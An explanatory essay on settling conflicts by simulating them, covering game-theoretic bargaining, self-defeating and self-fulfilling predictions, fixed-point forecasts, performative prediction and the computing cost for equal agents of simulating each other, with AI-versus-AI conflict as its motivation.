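# Simulating an opponent whose strategy depends on the simulation

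## What does it mean to settle a conflict by simulating it, and where does the circularity enter?

Settling a conflict by simulation is a proposal from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The two sides agree on terms in advance, simulate the fight they might otherwise have, and divide whatever they are disputing according to the result. Both avoid the losses of a real fight. Researchers who study conflict between advanced AI systems are interested in the idea, partly because such systems may be able to model one another more closely than human governments can.

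The outcome of a fight between capable agents depends on their decisions, which may in turn depend on the simulation. It is then unclear whether there is a definite outcome to simulate.

### Why fighting wastes value

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 to each. If they go to war, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10 whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These add up to 80, which is 20 less than the prize because of what the war costs the two sides. Any peaceful split that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 therefore leaves both sides better off than fighting would, and a split of 60 to 40 leaves each better off by 10.

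The political scientist Fearon (1995) generalized this in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which treats war as a costly lottery. If the stakes are scaled to 1, A wins with probability p, and the war costs the sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, then both would rather settle than fight whenever A's share is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The result assumes that a true probability of victory exists, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the stakes. The last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the sides can draw lots for something they can't divide. Fearon's example is Mafia dons, who apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. The forum essay *Freeing Thucydides*, about AI systems striking deals between rival powers, adds an exception. If each side values the other's losses for their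 own sake, the destruction is no longer a cost to both and the gain from a deal disappears.

Fearon finds two explanations for war that hold up when states are rational. One is that the states cannot trust each other to keep a deal. The other is that they disagree about their odds of winning, because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not.

Suppose that, in the example, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, while B puts A's chance at only 0.45. A then expects 75 − 10 = 65 from war, B expects 55 − 10 = 45, and neither will accept less. Together they demand 110 out of 100, so no split satisfies both. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates of A's chance differ by more than 20 percentage points, which is the combined cost of the war as a share of the stakes.

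Fearon draws on an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, their information must differ too. The sides could try to share what they know, but what they say is poor evidence, because each gets a better deal if the other thinks it strong and so has a reason to exaggerate.

The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that humans and AI systems of broadly human-level power would be unusually likely to disagree about the odds of victory. Many tests of AI ability are multiple-choice, with no obvious way to turn a score into a chance of military victory, and there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. These difficulties alone would not produce disagreement, since both sides could still settle on the same figure. But Goldstein adds that humans and AI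 systems may analyse the same data in quite different ways, and that many people may refuse to believe an AI could win at all. This is conjecture about a war that has never happened, though the argument only requires the two sides' estimates to differ by more than the costs of fighting can cover.

### The proposal

A simulation that both sides trust would replace their two private estimates with one shared result, called the verdict. The verdict may be a single outcome ("A wins") or a probability for each outcome ("A wins with probability 0.6"). Before running the simulation, the sides write down and commit to terms for every verdict it might return.

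If the simulation gives a probability, the obvious settlement is to split the 100 in proportion, with 60 for A and 40 for B. If it gives a single outcome, the simulated winner takes all 100, and A's expected share before the run is again 60. Either way, each side expects to gain 10 more than it would from war, because it avoids the 10 that war would have cost it.

Both sides have to commit to the simulation's result before running it. Suppose the simulation returns a win for A, and B is still free to refuse. B would fight, because the terms leave B with nothing, while a real war is still worth 30 to B if the odds haven't changed.

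The sides can sign without first agreeing on the odds, so this is more than an elaborate way of agreeing on 60 to 40. Consider the pair who could not reach a deal. A, who puts its chance of winning at 0.75, expects 75 from a simulated war and 65 from a real one. B expects 55 from the simulated war and 45 from the real one. Both sign, each thinking the other has misjudged the odds. At least one of them is wrong and finds out without fighting a war.

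They do need to trust the simulator, though not perfectly. A would still sign if it thought the simulator understated its chances by a few percentage points. If it thought the error was more than ten points, it would expect to do better in the real war and would refuse to sign.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) calls this proposal "simulated conflict." The paper is the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. The proposal builds on a 2006 argument by Robert Powell about territory that two countries cannot divide. Both countries trust a war simulator in which one of them wins a fraction p of the runs, and they agree that the territory goes to the winner of a single run. If the territory is worth d and war reduces each country's payoff by c, replacing war with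 the simulation raises their expected payoffs from pd − c and (1 − p)d − c to pd and (1 − p)d.

Clifton assumes the simulator can supply the number p. Later in the agenda, when discussing bargaining in which each side has secrets, Clifton asks how the parties could agree on the model behind such a number "without generating a regress of bargaining problems", and suggests deferring to a trusted third party. That worry concerns the choice of simulator. The circularity is a separate problem that would remain even if both sides trusted the simulator completely.

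*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) opens with a similar idea. Two parties on course for war over some territory tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead, which gives each party the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties act that leaves neither worse off, whatever would have happened without it. The example leaves open how anyone would find out each party's probability of winning.

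One line of work gets around that gap by having the sides play out a copy of the conflict themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has made navigable. Each can occupy it with a navy or merely announce a claim. If both send navies, they go to war, and if only one does, it wins the seaway. Instead of acting at sea, each country writes its choice on paper, both reveal their choices, and they carry out an arrangement they fixed in advance for that pair of choices. They pick the arrangements so that each is at least as good for both countries as what the same choices would have led to at sea, and better for at least one.

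Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend these "token games" by letting the sides promise payments as well. They want to address the problem from the worked example: even sides that can bind themselves may fail to agree on terms if each expects the real conflict to go in its favor. A token game doesn't require anyone to predict anyone else's choices, but it does assume that each country would choose on paper as it would have chosen at sea.

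### Choices that depend on other choices

The worked example assumed the figure of 0.6. In a real dispute, the figure would depend partly on physical facts, such as the range of a missile or the depth of a river, and partly on what the two sides choose to do. Circularity can enter through these choices but not through the physical facts, even though those may be hard to simulate. A contest much smaller than a war is enough to show this.

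In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, showing heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The loser pays the winner 1. A general who can guard only one of two mountain passes plays much the same game against an enemy who will come through one of them, with the general as the matcher.

A strategy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it may face. Matching pennies has only one situation, so "play heads" is a complete strategy. In a war, a strategy would have to cover, for example, what a side does after losing its fleet or after learning what a simulation predicted.

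A best response is the strategy that serves an agent best, given what the other side does. If the mismatcher plays heads, the matcher's best response is heads. The mismatcher then does best by switching to tails, and the matcher does best by following. The mismatcher's best response to that is heads, so the cycle repeats.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per side, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. As the loop shows, matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player settles on one face of the coin. It does have one if the players may use mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from playing heads and 1 − 2q from playing tails. If q is above 1/2, the matcher should always play heads, and if q is below 1/2, the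 matcher should always play tails. In both cases the mismatcher loses on average. The matcher has nothing to exploit only when q = 1/2. The same calculation applies to the matcher's coin, so in equilibrium both players play heads with probability 1/2.

### Where the circularity enters

Weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere. Their simulations take a lot of computation and are sometimes wrong, but they aren't circular, because the atmosphere contains no model of the forecaster and tomorrow's rain doesn't depend on the forecast. In a conflict between two armies, however, circularity can enter in three places.

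Each simulated side's strategy includes a model of the other side, which in turn includes a model of the first. For instance, the defender guards the north pass because it thinks the attacker expects to find the guard in the south. To simulate the defender, the simulator has to work out what the defender believes about the attacker, including what it thinks the attacker believes about the defender. This regress has no obvious stopping point. Even if it does stop, simulating an agent as capable as the simulator may take as much computing power as running that agent.

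The real sides react to the verdict after the simulation, when they learn the result and act differently because of it. Suppose the simulation predicts that the attacker will come through the north pass. The defender moves its army north, and the attacker, who has read the same prediction, goes south. The verdict would have been correct only if the armies had not seen it.

Binding terms weaken this effect, because sides that have agreed not to fight can no longer respond to the prediction by fighting differently. The terms still leave open whether the simulation should describe a war in which the armies know its prediction. This matters because the terms are meant to give each side what it could have expected from fighting, which may depend on whether the armies would have known the prediction. A side that can still back out will compare its share with what it could expect from fighting now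 that it knows the prediction.

An agent can anticipate being simulated and choose or change its strategy for that reason before anyone runs the simulation. For example, if B knows that the simulator will read its standing orders, it can order its army to fight to the last soldier, hoping the verdict will give it a larger share. B might never give that order for a real war, in which its soldiers would have to obey it. B could also prepare for the simulation by hiding a weapon from the simulator.

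In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, and at rock-paper-scissors a player who does this always wins. An opponent who expects to be simulated therefore has a reason to act beforehand, if only by refusing to play.

These effects can occur separately. If a third party simulated the war in secret and then destroyed the verdict, neither side would have anything to react to or prepare for, but each army would still choose its pass by thinking about what the other would do. If both armies followed fixed orders that ignored the enemy, neither would model the other, but whoever wrote the orders could still write them to do well in the simulation.

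## Can a prediction hold once the opponent knows it?

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem", Sherlock Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can take a boat to the continent. Professor Moriarty, who intends to kill him, is chasing him. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury, so each man has to choose between two stations, and if they choose the same one Holmes dies. Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, which is a reason to get off at Canterbury. Moriarty can work this out and go to Canterbury himself, which is a reason for Holmes to stay on to Dover, and the reasoning can continue like this without end.

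The economist Oskar Morgenstern used the chase in 1928, and again in 1935, to illustrate the problem with forecasting people who can respond to the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Morgenstern thought accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. Holmes and Moriarty would make a published forecast of their choices false, just as the two armies at the mountain passes did.

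In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann published an answer that uses probabilities. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes gets away through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty travels on. Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains. In equilibrium Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6 and Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, so they meet with probability 0.48. Even if both men knew these probabilities, neither would gain by changing his plans.

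A forecast can hold after the opponent learns it if it gives probabilities and each side only wants to do well in the game. An opponent whose main goal is to prove the forecast wrong is harder to forecast.

### Scriven's avoider

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) considers an agent that cares more about falsifying a prediction than about which option it chooses. He thought this was common "in cards, business, love, and war". Such an agent, an avoider, works out what someone predicts it will do and does something else.

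The argument assumes that the avoider is rational, has at least two options, knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what that information implies before it has to choose. Suppose the information implies that the avoider will take the north pass. The avoider works this out too and takes the south pass. The information implied something false, so some of it must be wrong. If all of it is correct, it can't imply any particular choice. In both cases, the predictor can't work out a correct prediction from its information, even if it never announces one.

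The avoider always does the opposite of what is predicted, but a predictor can't exploit this by reversing its answer if the avoider can duplicate the whole calculation. If the predictor calculates "north" and answers "south" instead, the avoider duplicates the reversal too and goes north. Reversing again only brings back the first answer. With more than two options, knowing that the avoider will do something else is also not much use, because ruling out one of ten passes leaves nine to guard.

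Predicting percentages doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the forecast is that an avoider will go north 60% of the time, it can go north 40% of the time instead. Holmes would neither gain nor lose by doing this, because in equilibrium both stations are equally good for him. Even a slight wish to embarrass the forecaster would therefore be enough to make him change his odds.

An avoider that can't duplicate the calculation can still choose at random. In Scriven's Cold War example, the Soviet Union chooses between bombing New York and Los Angeles, and American defences have a 75% chance of stopping the attack if they are all in the right city. The Americans will guess the city correctly half the time, so their overall chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%. If the Soviet Union adds three cities, that chance falls to 15%. A simulator could calculate these percentages but couldn't predict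 which city would be attacked.

The assumption easiest to challenge is that the avoider can match the predictor's information. A predictor with a secret source might well succeed, and Scriven advises it to save the secret for a very large gain, because acting on a prediction tends to reveal the source. The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that the two sides may not both have time to finish calculating what the other will do. Neither point helps a simulator whose verdict the sides will read, because the avoider only has to read the result, not match the simulator's data or speed.

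### The avoider as a program

An avoider can be a very simple machine. This one attacks through one of two passes:

```
prediction = predict(this_program)
if prediction is "north": attack south
otherwise: attack north
```

Here `predict` stands for any program that takes another program's code and returns "north" or "south". The first line is legitimate because programmers have standard ways to give a program access to its own code.

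Suppose `predict` always returns a correct answer. When the avoider runs, its first line applies `predict` to the avoider's own code. If the result is "north", the second line sends the attack south. If the result is "south", the third line sends the attack north. `predict` is wrong in both cases, and it has no other result to return, so the supposition is false. Every predictor therefore gives a wrong answer or no answer for at least one program.

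A predictor that works by running the other program never returns an answer for the avoider. The avoider's first line calls `predict` on the avoider, which runs that first line again, so the predictor never reaches the second line.

Alan Turing used the same construction in 1936 to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to report correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The avoider gives his result if "attack south" becomes "stop", "attack north" becomes "run forever", and `predict` returns "runs forever" or "stops". The program then stops exactly when it is predicted to run forever. On this account, avoiding a prediction has nothing to do with free will or human psychology, and a predictor can't overcome the problem with better data or a faster computer.

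The proof allows a different predictor to succeed. If `predict` returns "north" for this avoider, a second program that runs `predict` and reverses its answer will predict this avoider correctly. But someone can then write a new avoider that runs the second program. Scriven compares this to Gödel's theorem in logic, where strengthening a system of arithmetic lets it prove a formula it couldn't prove before but always leaves another unprovable.

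The builders of a simulator therefore can't promise a correct verdict for every pair of strategies if those strategies can run the simulator or read its output. They could promise this for a narrower class, such as strategies that never use the simulator.

### Predicting from inside and from outside

The avoider program always does something definite, so it can be hard to see why nobody should be able to predict it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, answer this by distinguishing embedded predictors from external ones, which are outside the system and don't affect it with their predictions. An embedded predictor is part of the system, and its prediction is a physical event with consequences.

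Let A be the avoider's action and P the embedded predictor's printed answer, each either 0 or 1. In a deterministic world, the laws and starting conditions fix both values. An external predictor's own prediction, P*, isn't fixed in this way, so it can always set P* equal to A. The embedded predictor is correct only if P = A, which is an extra condition on two values that are already fixed. If the avoider reads P and does the opposite, then A = 1 − P. A correct prediction would then require P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

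Rummens and Cuypers then add a rule that the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. Anyone, including the predictor, can now work out that it will print 0 and the avoider will choose 1. But if the predictor printed 1, the avoider would choose 0. Scriven had concluded that the available information implies no particular choice. This example shows that it can imply one, even though the predictor can't print that choice without changing it. A faster predictor would have the same problem if it still had to answer early enough for the avoider to react.

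The war that would follow a given verdict therefore has a definite outcome (or definite odds, if chance plays a part), even when no verdict would correctly predict the war that follows it. An arbiter outside the conflict could compute that outcome and keep it secret, but the sides need to see a verdict to divide the stakes. Once they read it, the verdict describes a war between sides that hadn't read it, which matters to any side that can still back out.

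In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) explains the difficulty in terms of cause and effect. The avoider is a box that flashes a green light when given the prediction "red" and a red light when given "green". Such a box would be easy to build, and nothing about determinism prevents it. Every chain of causes that leads to the flash passes through the prediction, so the predictor can't work out the flash without first working out its own answer. Ismael calls this an interference effect, and it disappears if the predictor hides its answer from the box.

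A forecast has a negligible effect on the tides but a severe effect on an election. In a war, it affects only the decisions that depend on the predicted outcome, so the size of the problem depends on how much of the war the sides could still fight differently.

Publishing a forecast can also help make it true. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. Similarly, a verdict that A will win might cause B's allies to desert, which makes the verdict true. There may then be several verdicts that would each come true if published.

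Rummens and Cuypers write the general problem as P = f(P), where f gives the action that follows each prediction, and they expect it to usually have no solution. That is too pessimistic if the prediction can be a probability. The avoider's equation, P = 1 − P, has no solution if P must be 0 or 1, but P = 1/2 solves it.

### Forecasts that come true when published

Two papers in 1954 showed how general this escape is. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with published forecasts of market prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out their shared idea in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Suppliers read a price forecast P and change how much they produce, which leads to an actual price R(P). The forecast is correct if P = R(P). Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such forecast exists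 if R is continuous and stays within bounds.

A prediction is self-consistent if it stays true when everyone it concerns knows it and responds to it. Mathematicians call such a prediction a fixed point of the response.

Both papers relied on a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The argument is short for a single probability. Let f(x) be A's true chance of winning once the simulator has published the figure x, and suppose f is continuous, so that a tiny change in the published figure never causes a sudden change in the true one. The gap f(x) − x can't be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 1, because f(x) is always between 0 and 1. Since the gap changes without jumping, it must be zero for some x in that range, and there the published chance equals the true chance.

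Brouwer's theorem extends this to several dimensions. A verdict that gives probabilities for victory, defeat and stalemate is a point in a triangle, since the three numbers add up to 1. The sides' response moves each point to a point in the same triangle. If this movement is continuous, at least one point stays where it is.

For example, suppose a high published chance makes A careless and B careful, so that publishing x makes A's true chance 0.8 − 0.5x. If the simulator publishes 0.8, the true chance becomes 0.4, and if it publishes 0.4, the true chance becomes 0.6. The self-consistent forecast satisfies

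x = 0.8 − 0.5x, so 1.5x = 0.8 and x = 8/15, or about 0.53.

With this response, the simulator could also find the figure by trial and error. Starting at 0.8 and publishing each new true chance in turn gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, with the error halving at every step. This method can fail when the response is stronger. If publishing x makes the true chance 1 − x, the sequence starting at 0.8 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever and never reaches the fixed point at 1/2. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a self-fulfilling forecast exists but doesn't provide a method for finding it.

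In the dispute over a prize worth 100, where war costs each side 10, suppose the simulator publishes 8/15. The terms then give A about 53 and B about 47. A side that could still back out would expect 10 less from fighting, so both settle. If the simulator published 0.4, the terms would give A 40. But once that figure was public, A's true chance of winning would be 0.6, so it could expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and would refuse the terms. The published figure doesn't have to be exactly right, because the cost of war leaves a margin. Here, neither side gains by backing out as long as the figure is between about 0.47 and 0.6.

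The main practical objection, which Palacio-Vera raises, is that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know people's entire response to a forecast, including how far they believe it, so a correct forecast might exist without anyone finding it. A conflict simulator could have an advantage over a price forecaster, because a complete strategy includes what a side does on learning a verdict. Given both strategies, the simulator could give the simulated sides trial verdicts and compute what they do next.

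The guarantee also doesn't carry over to every richer model. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

### When the response jumps

Scriven objected to Simon's result because voters may not respond continuously. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters switch sides as soon as a poll shows that candidate winning. The response then jumps when the forecast passes 50%. If enough voters switch, no published poll can be right.

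Something similar could happen in a war between A and B if a neutral power wants neither side to dominate. If A's published chance of winning is above 1/2, the neutral power joins B, and A's true chance is 0.2. If the published chance is 1/2 or less, it joins A, and A's true chance is 0.8. Every published figure up to 1/2 is therefore too low, and every figure above 1/2 is too high. The published and true chances are never equal because the true chance drops abruptly from 0.8 to 0.2 as the published one passes 1/2.

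The cost of war is too small to offset a drop this large. If the simulator publishes 1/2, A gets 50 from the settlement but could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 would have done no harm, because publishing 1/2 would then be wrong by only 5 points, which is less than the cost of war.

Rational opponents produce jumps too, since the general guarding two mountain passes switches completely once the odds tip from one pass to the other.

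Randomising can make the published prediction match the true chance. Suppose the neutral power decides by lottery, and its chance of joining B rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the published figure goes from 0.45 to 0.55. A's true chance then falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 instead of jumping, and it is 0.5 when the published figure is 0.5. Mixed strategies play the same role in a Nash equilibrium. A general who finds both passes equally good can choose between them in any proportion, and some proportion makes the prediction consistent. Reflective oracles also use randomness. They are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that may consult the oracle, and they answer at random where a definite answer would make itself false.

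All this holds only if the responding side is willing to randomise. If the neutral power keeps its sharp threshold, the forecaster can randomise instead.

### Performative prediction

Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied self-altering forecasts under the name performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as a situation where making a prediction can change the reality being predicted. For example, a school system may give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The help changes who graduates, and the next model is trained on the changed data.

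A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that result from using it. If its owners retrain it on those data, they get the same model, so it is a fixed point of retraining. Most early results assumed that predictions influence outcomes only weakly and smoothly. In Wisconsin public schools, however, the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example that is another form of the avoider. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who always retrains on the latest outcome publishes 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. If the forecaster instead starts at 1/2 and then publishes the average of all past outcomes, the forecasts are 1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2.

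Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this. Their result applies to any learning method with low regret, which means that over many rounds its total error is not much worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The forecaster runs the method, keeps every model it produces, and chooses one of them at random for each new forecast. This mixture is approximately stable however people respond, and the approximation improves with more rounds. The proof works because these methods have low regret even against an adversary who picks the data after seeing the model, and a population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than such an adversary. Almost the same proof covers several forecasters whose models jointly shape the data, as would happen if each side in a conflict ran its own simulator.

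Finding a single stable model can take far more computation. Such a model may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding one can be as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class that includes finding Nash equilibria. Researchers believe no fast general method exists for solving PPAD problems.

A stable mixture of predictions is a weaker guarantee than a single self-consistent prediction because it is accurate only on average. Suppose the simulator in the neutral power example publishes 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The true chance is 0.8 after the first figure and 0.2 after the second, so it averages 0.5, almost the same as the average forecast. Yet each published figure is wrong by about 30 points, and anyone who understands the neutral power can tell whether it is too high or too low. Before publication, A and B each expect a share of about 50 from the settlement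 and about 40 from war, but once the figure is published, one side will want to fight. A randomised verdict can therefore settle this dispute if both sides commit before the draw, but not if they can wait for the result.

Perdomo's 2025 paper proves a closely related result about calibration, the requirement that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. A forecaster who randomises can efficiently pass a wide range of calibration tests, even when outcomes respond abruptly to the forecast. The paper's algorithms guarantee this for tests that change gradually with the forecast, so the simulator above could still fail a test that treats 0.50 and 0.51 as completely different. Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Similarly, forecasts that always stay close to 1/2 against an avoider are right on average but don't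 help predict what the avoider will do next.

These methods also learn over many rounds, but two sides fight a particular war at most once. The rounds would have to take place inside the simulator, with simulated sides reacting to one trial verdict after another, and each trial would require simulating the war again. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method that also finds stable mixtures without assuming a continuous response, but needs exponentially fewer trials.

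## How much computing power does it take to simulate an equal?

Each trial run of the war has to include both sides' thinking, which may take more computing power than any other part if the sides are as capable as the simulator. If they are also trying to simulate each other, each calculation has to contain the other, and perhaps no amount of computing power would let both finish.

### The Compatibility Premise

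Scriven assumed that his avoider has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it has to act. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) pointed out that his argument works only if the predictor has enough as well. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too weak, and a better one might have succeeded.

The computing power that the predictor and the avoider each need depends on how much the other uses. The more the avoider calculates, the more the predictor has to calculate to find the result, and the more the predictor calculates, the more the avoider has to duplicate. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

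Lewis and Richardson think an ambiguity hides the Compatibility Premise. Against any given avoider, a predictor could have enough computing power to finish, and against any given predictor, an avoider could have enough. It doesn't follow that both could have enough against each other. They compare this with a model of arms races by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which each country's demand for weapons depends on how many the other has. The Compatibility Premise corresponds to the assumption that some pair of stockpiles would satisfy both countries at once. If each country insists on having more weapons than the other, either can build enough to be satisfied for the moment, but no pair of stockpiles satisfies both.

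Lewis and Richardson draw two diagrams, with the avoider's computing power on one axis and the predictor's on the other. Each diagram marks the area where the predictor has enough to finish and the area where the avoider does. If the premise is true, these areas overlap where both have a great deal of computing power; otherwise, they never overlap.

If only the predictor finishes, it succeeds, because the avoider can't learn the prediction in time to contradict it. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess, so the avoider succeeds unless the guess is right. If both finish, the avoider contradicts the prediction, as Scriven said.

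Lewis and Richardson treat Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject the premise. Their assumptions support this, though it may look like begging the question. The predictor and the avoider both have perfect data and never miscalculate. In a deterministic world, the predictor would therefore be right whenever it finished its calculation, but the avoider would make it wrong whenever the avoider finished too. So the two can't both finish.

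Scriven could try to avoid this by giving the avoider unlimited computing power. It would then wait to choose until it had either duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor could never finish. Lewis and Richardson agree that nobody could predict such an avoider, but if an avoider can have unlimited power, so can a predictor. If either finished, the other eventually would too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So the premise can be false only if both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle. It is certainly not possible in a war, where the defender has to choose a pass before the attacker arrives.

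### A simple model of the cost

Two equations can illustrate the problem. Suppose A spends *a* hours on its own reasoning and needs s<sub>A</sub> hours to simulate each hour of B's work. B spends *b* hours on its own reasoning and needs s<sub>B</sub> hours to simulate each hour of A's. Their total times are

T<sub>A</sub> = a + s<sub>A</sub>T<sub>B</sub>

T<sub>B</sub> = b + s<sub>B</sub>T<sub>A</sub>

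Substituting the equation for B into the one for A gives

T<sub>A</sub> = (a + s<sub>A</sub>b) / (1 − s<sub>A</sub>s<sub>B</sub>).

This is a finite, positive time only if s<sub>A</sub> × s<sub>B</sub> is less than 1. The table shows the results when each side's own reasoning takes 100 hours. The numbers are made up, and real computing times may not be proportional in this way.

| s<sub>A</sub> | s<sub>B</sub> | Product | A's total hours | B's total hours |
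|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no solution | no solution |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | no solution | no solution |

If A spends 100 hours on its own reasoning and each level of simulation takes half as long as the level before, A spends 50 hours simulating B's reasoning, 25 simulating B's simulation of A's reasoning, and so on. The levels never end, but the total is 200 hours. When two equals simulate each other step by step, every level takes another 100 hours, so the total is infinite.

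In the last row of the table, A's computers are ten times faster than B's, so A can repeat an hour of B's work in six minutes, but B needs ten hours to repeat an hour of A's. Substituting these figures gives T<sub>A</sub> = 110 + T<sub>A</sub>, which no number satisfies. The same happens with any difference in speed, because B's simulation slows down by the same factor as A's speeds up.

A shortcut, meaning a way to get the result of a calculation without repeating every step, can make the total finite, and it may be enough for one side to have one. If A can simulate B with 0.2 times the computation B uses, and B needs 3 times the computation A uses to simulate A, then B's simulation is very inefficient, but A's shortcut is good enough that both finish.

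The regress also ends if one side stops. Faster hardware can then let the other side finish, though it can't let both finish. Suppose both have to act after 150 hours, and A is ten times faster. B can't finish simulating A, so at the deadline it acts on whatever it has worked out. A needs 15 hours to repeat B's 150 hours of work and 100 hours for its own reasoning, so it finishes in 115. This case falls in the area of Lewis and Richardson's diagrams where only the predictor finishes. If A and B had equally fast hardware, A would need 250 hours, and neither could predict the other in time.

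A finite total in the table means that both calculations end, but they may still be wrong. If B is an avoider and both sides finish, A's prediction of B and B's calculation of that prediction can't both be correct, so at least one shortcut must have given a wrong answer. Two sides that only want to win could both be right about the odds, as Holmes and Moriarty were in equilibrium.

### What limits shortcuts

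A program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time performs about a million additions. Anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can predict its result with one addition, one multiplication and one division. An agent's reasoning might contain similar regularities. For example, a general might spend hours on calculations but always decide to guard the pass nearest the capital.

Without a shortcut, the simulator can read the agent's code and carry out each instruction in turn. This universal simulation works for any program, but it usually takes more steps than the program itself, because the simulator also has to look up the instructions and keep track of the program's memory. For Turing machines, a simplified model of computers, F. C. Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that one machine can simulate T steps of any other in roughly T × log T steps. For a billion steps, the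 logarithm is about 30. Two sides with the same hardware could run each other's code directly with almost no overhead, but each would still need about one step for every step it simulates, which is too many for both to simulate each other in full.

The linear speedup theorem for Turing machines doesn't get around this. It shows that any machine can be made faster by any constant factor if it packs several symbols into one and handles them in a single step, which amounts to giving it better hardware. An opponent with the original symbols would need several steps to reproduce each of the larger ones, so the speedup again makes simulation easier for one side and harder for the other.

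The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some programs can't be replaced by much faster ones that give the same answers. The proof uses an avoider with a time limit. This program, D, receives another program's code, runs that program with the code as input for a limited number of steps, and returns the opposite answer. No faster program F that finishes within the limit can match D on every input, because when D receives F's code, it runs F on that code and returns the opposite of F's answer.

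D takes only slightly longer than the limit it sets for other programs. So for almost any reasonable time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, there are problems that can be solved in about f(n) × log f(n) steps but not in substantially fewer than f(n). If an agent's behaviour depends on solving such a problem, no predictor can use much less computing than the agent and still be right in every situation.

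The computer scientist Shane Legg proved a related result about learning to predict in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor takes the sequence of 0s and 1s so far, such as an army's past choices between two passes, and predicts the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, by the length of the shortest program that computes it.

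For every predictor, there is a sequence in which each term is the opposite of the predictor's prediction. The program that generates this sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions to reverse each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be at least about that complex itself, even with unlimited data and computing power. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than this is enough.

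A predictor that randomises its guesses does no better than chance against a sequence that always takes the value the predictor is less likely to guess. The argument also applies to computing time, because reversing an answer takes very little computation. For every deterministic predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step and that takes hardly any longer to generate than to predict.

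### What the theorems leave open

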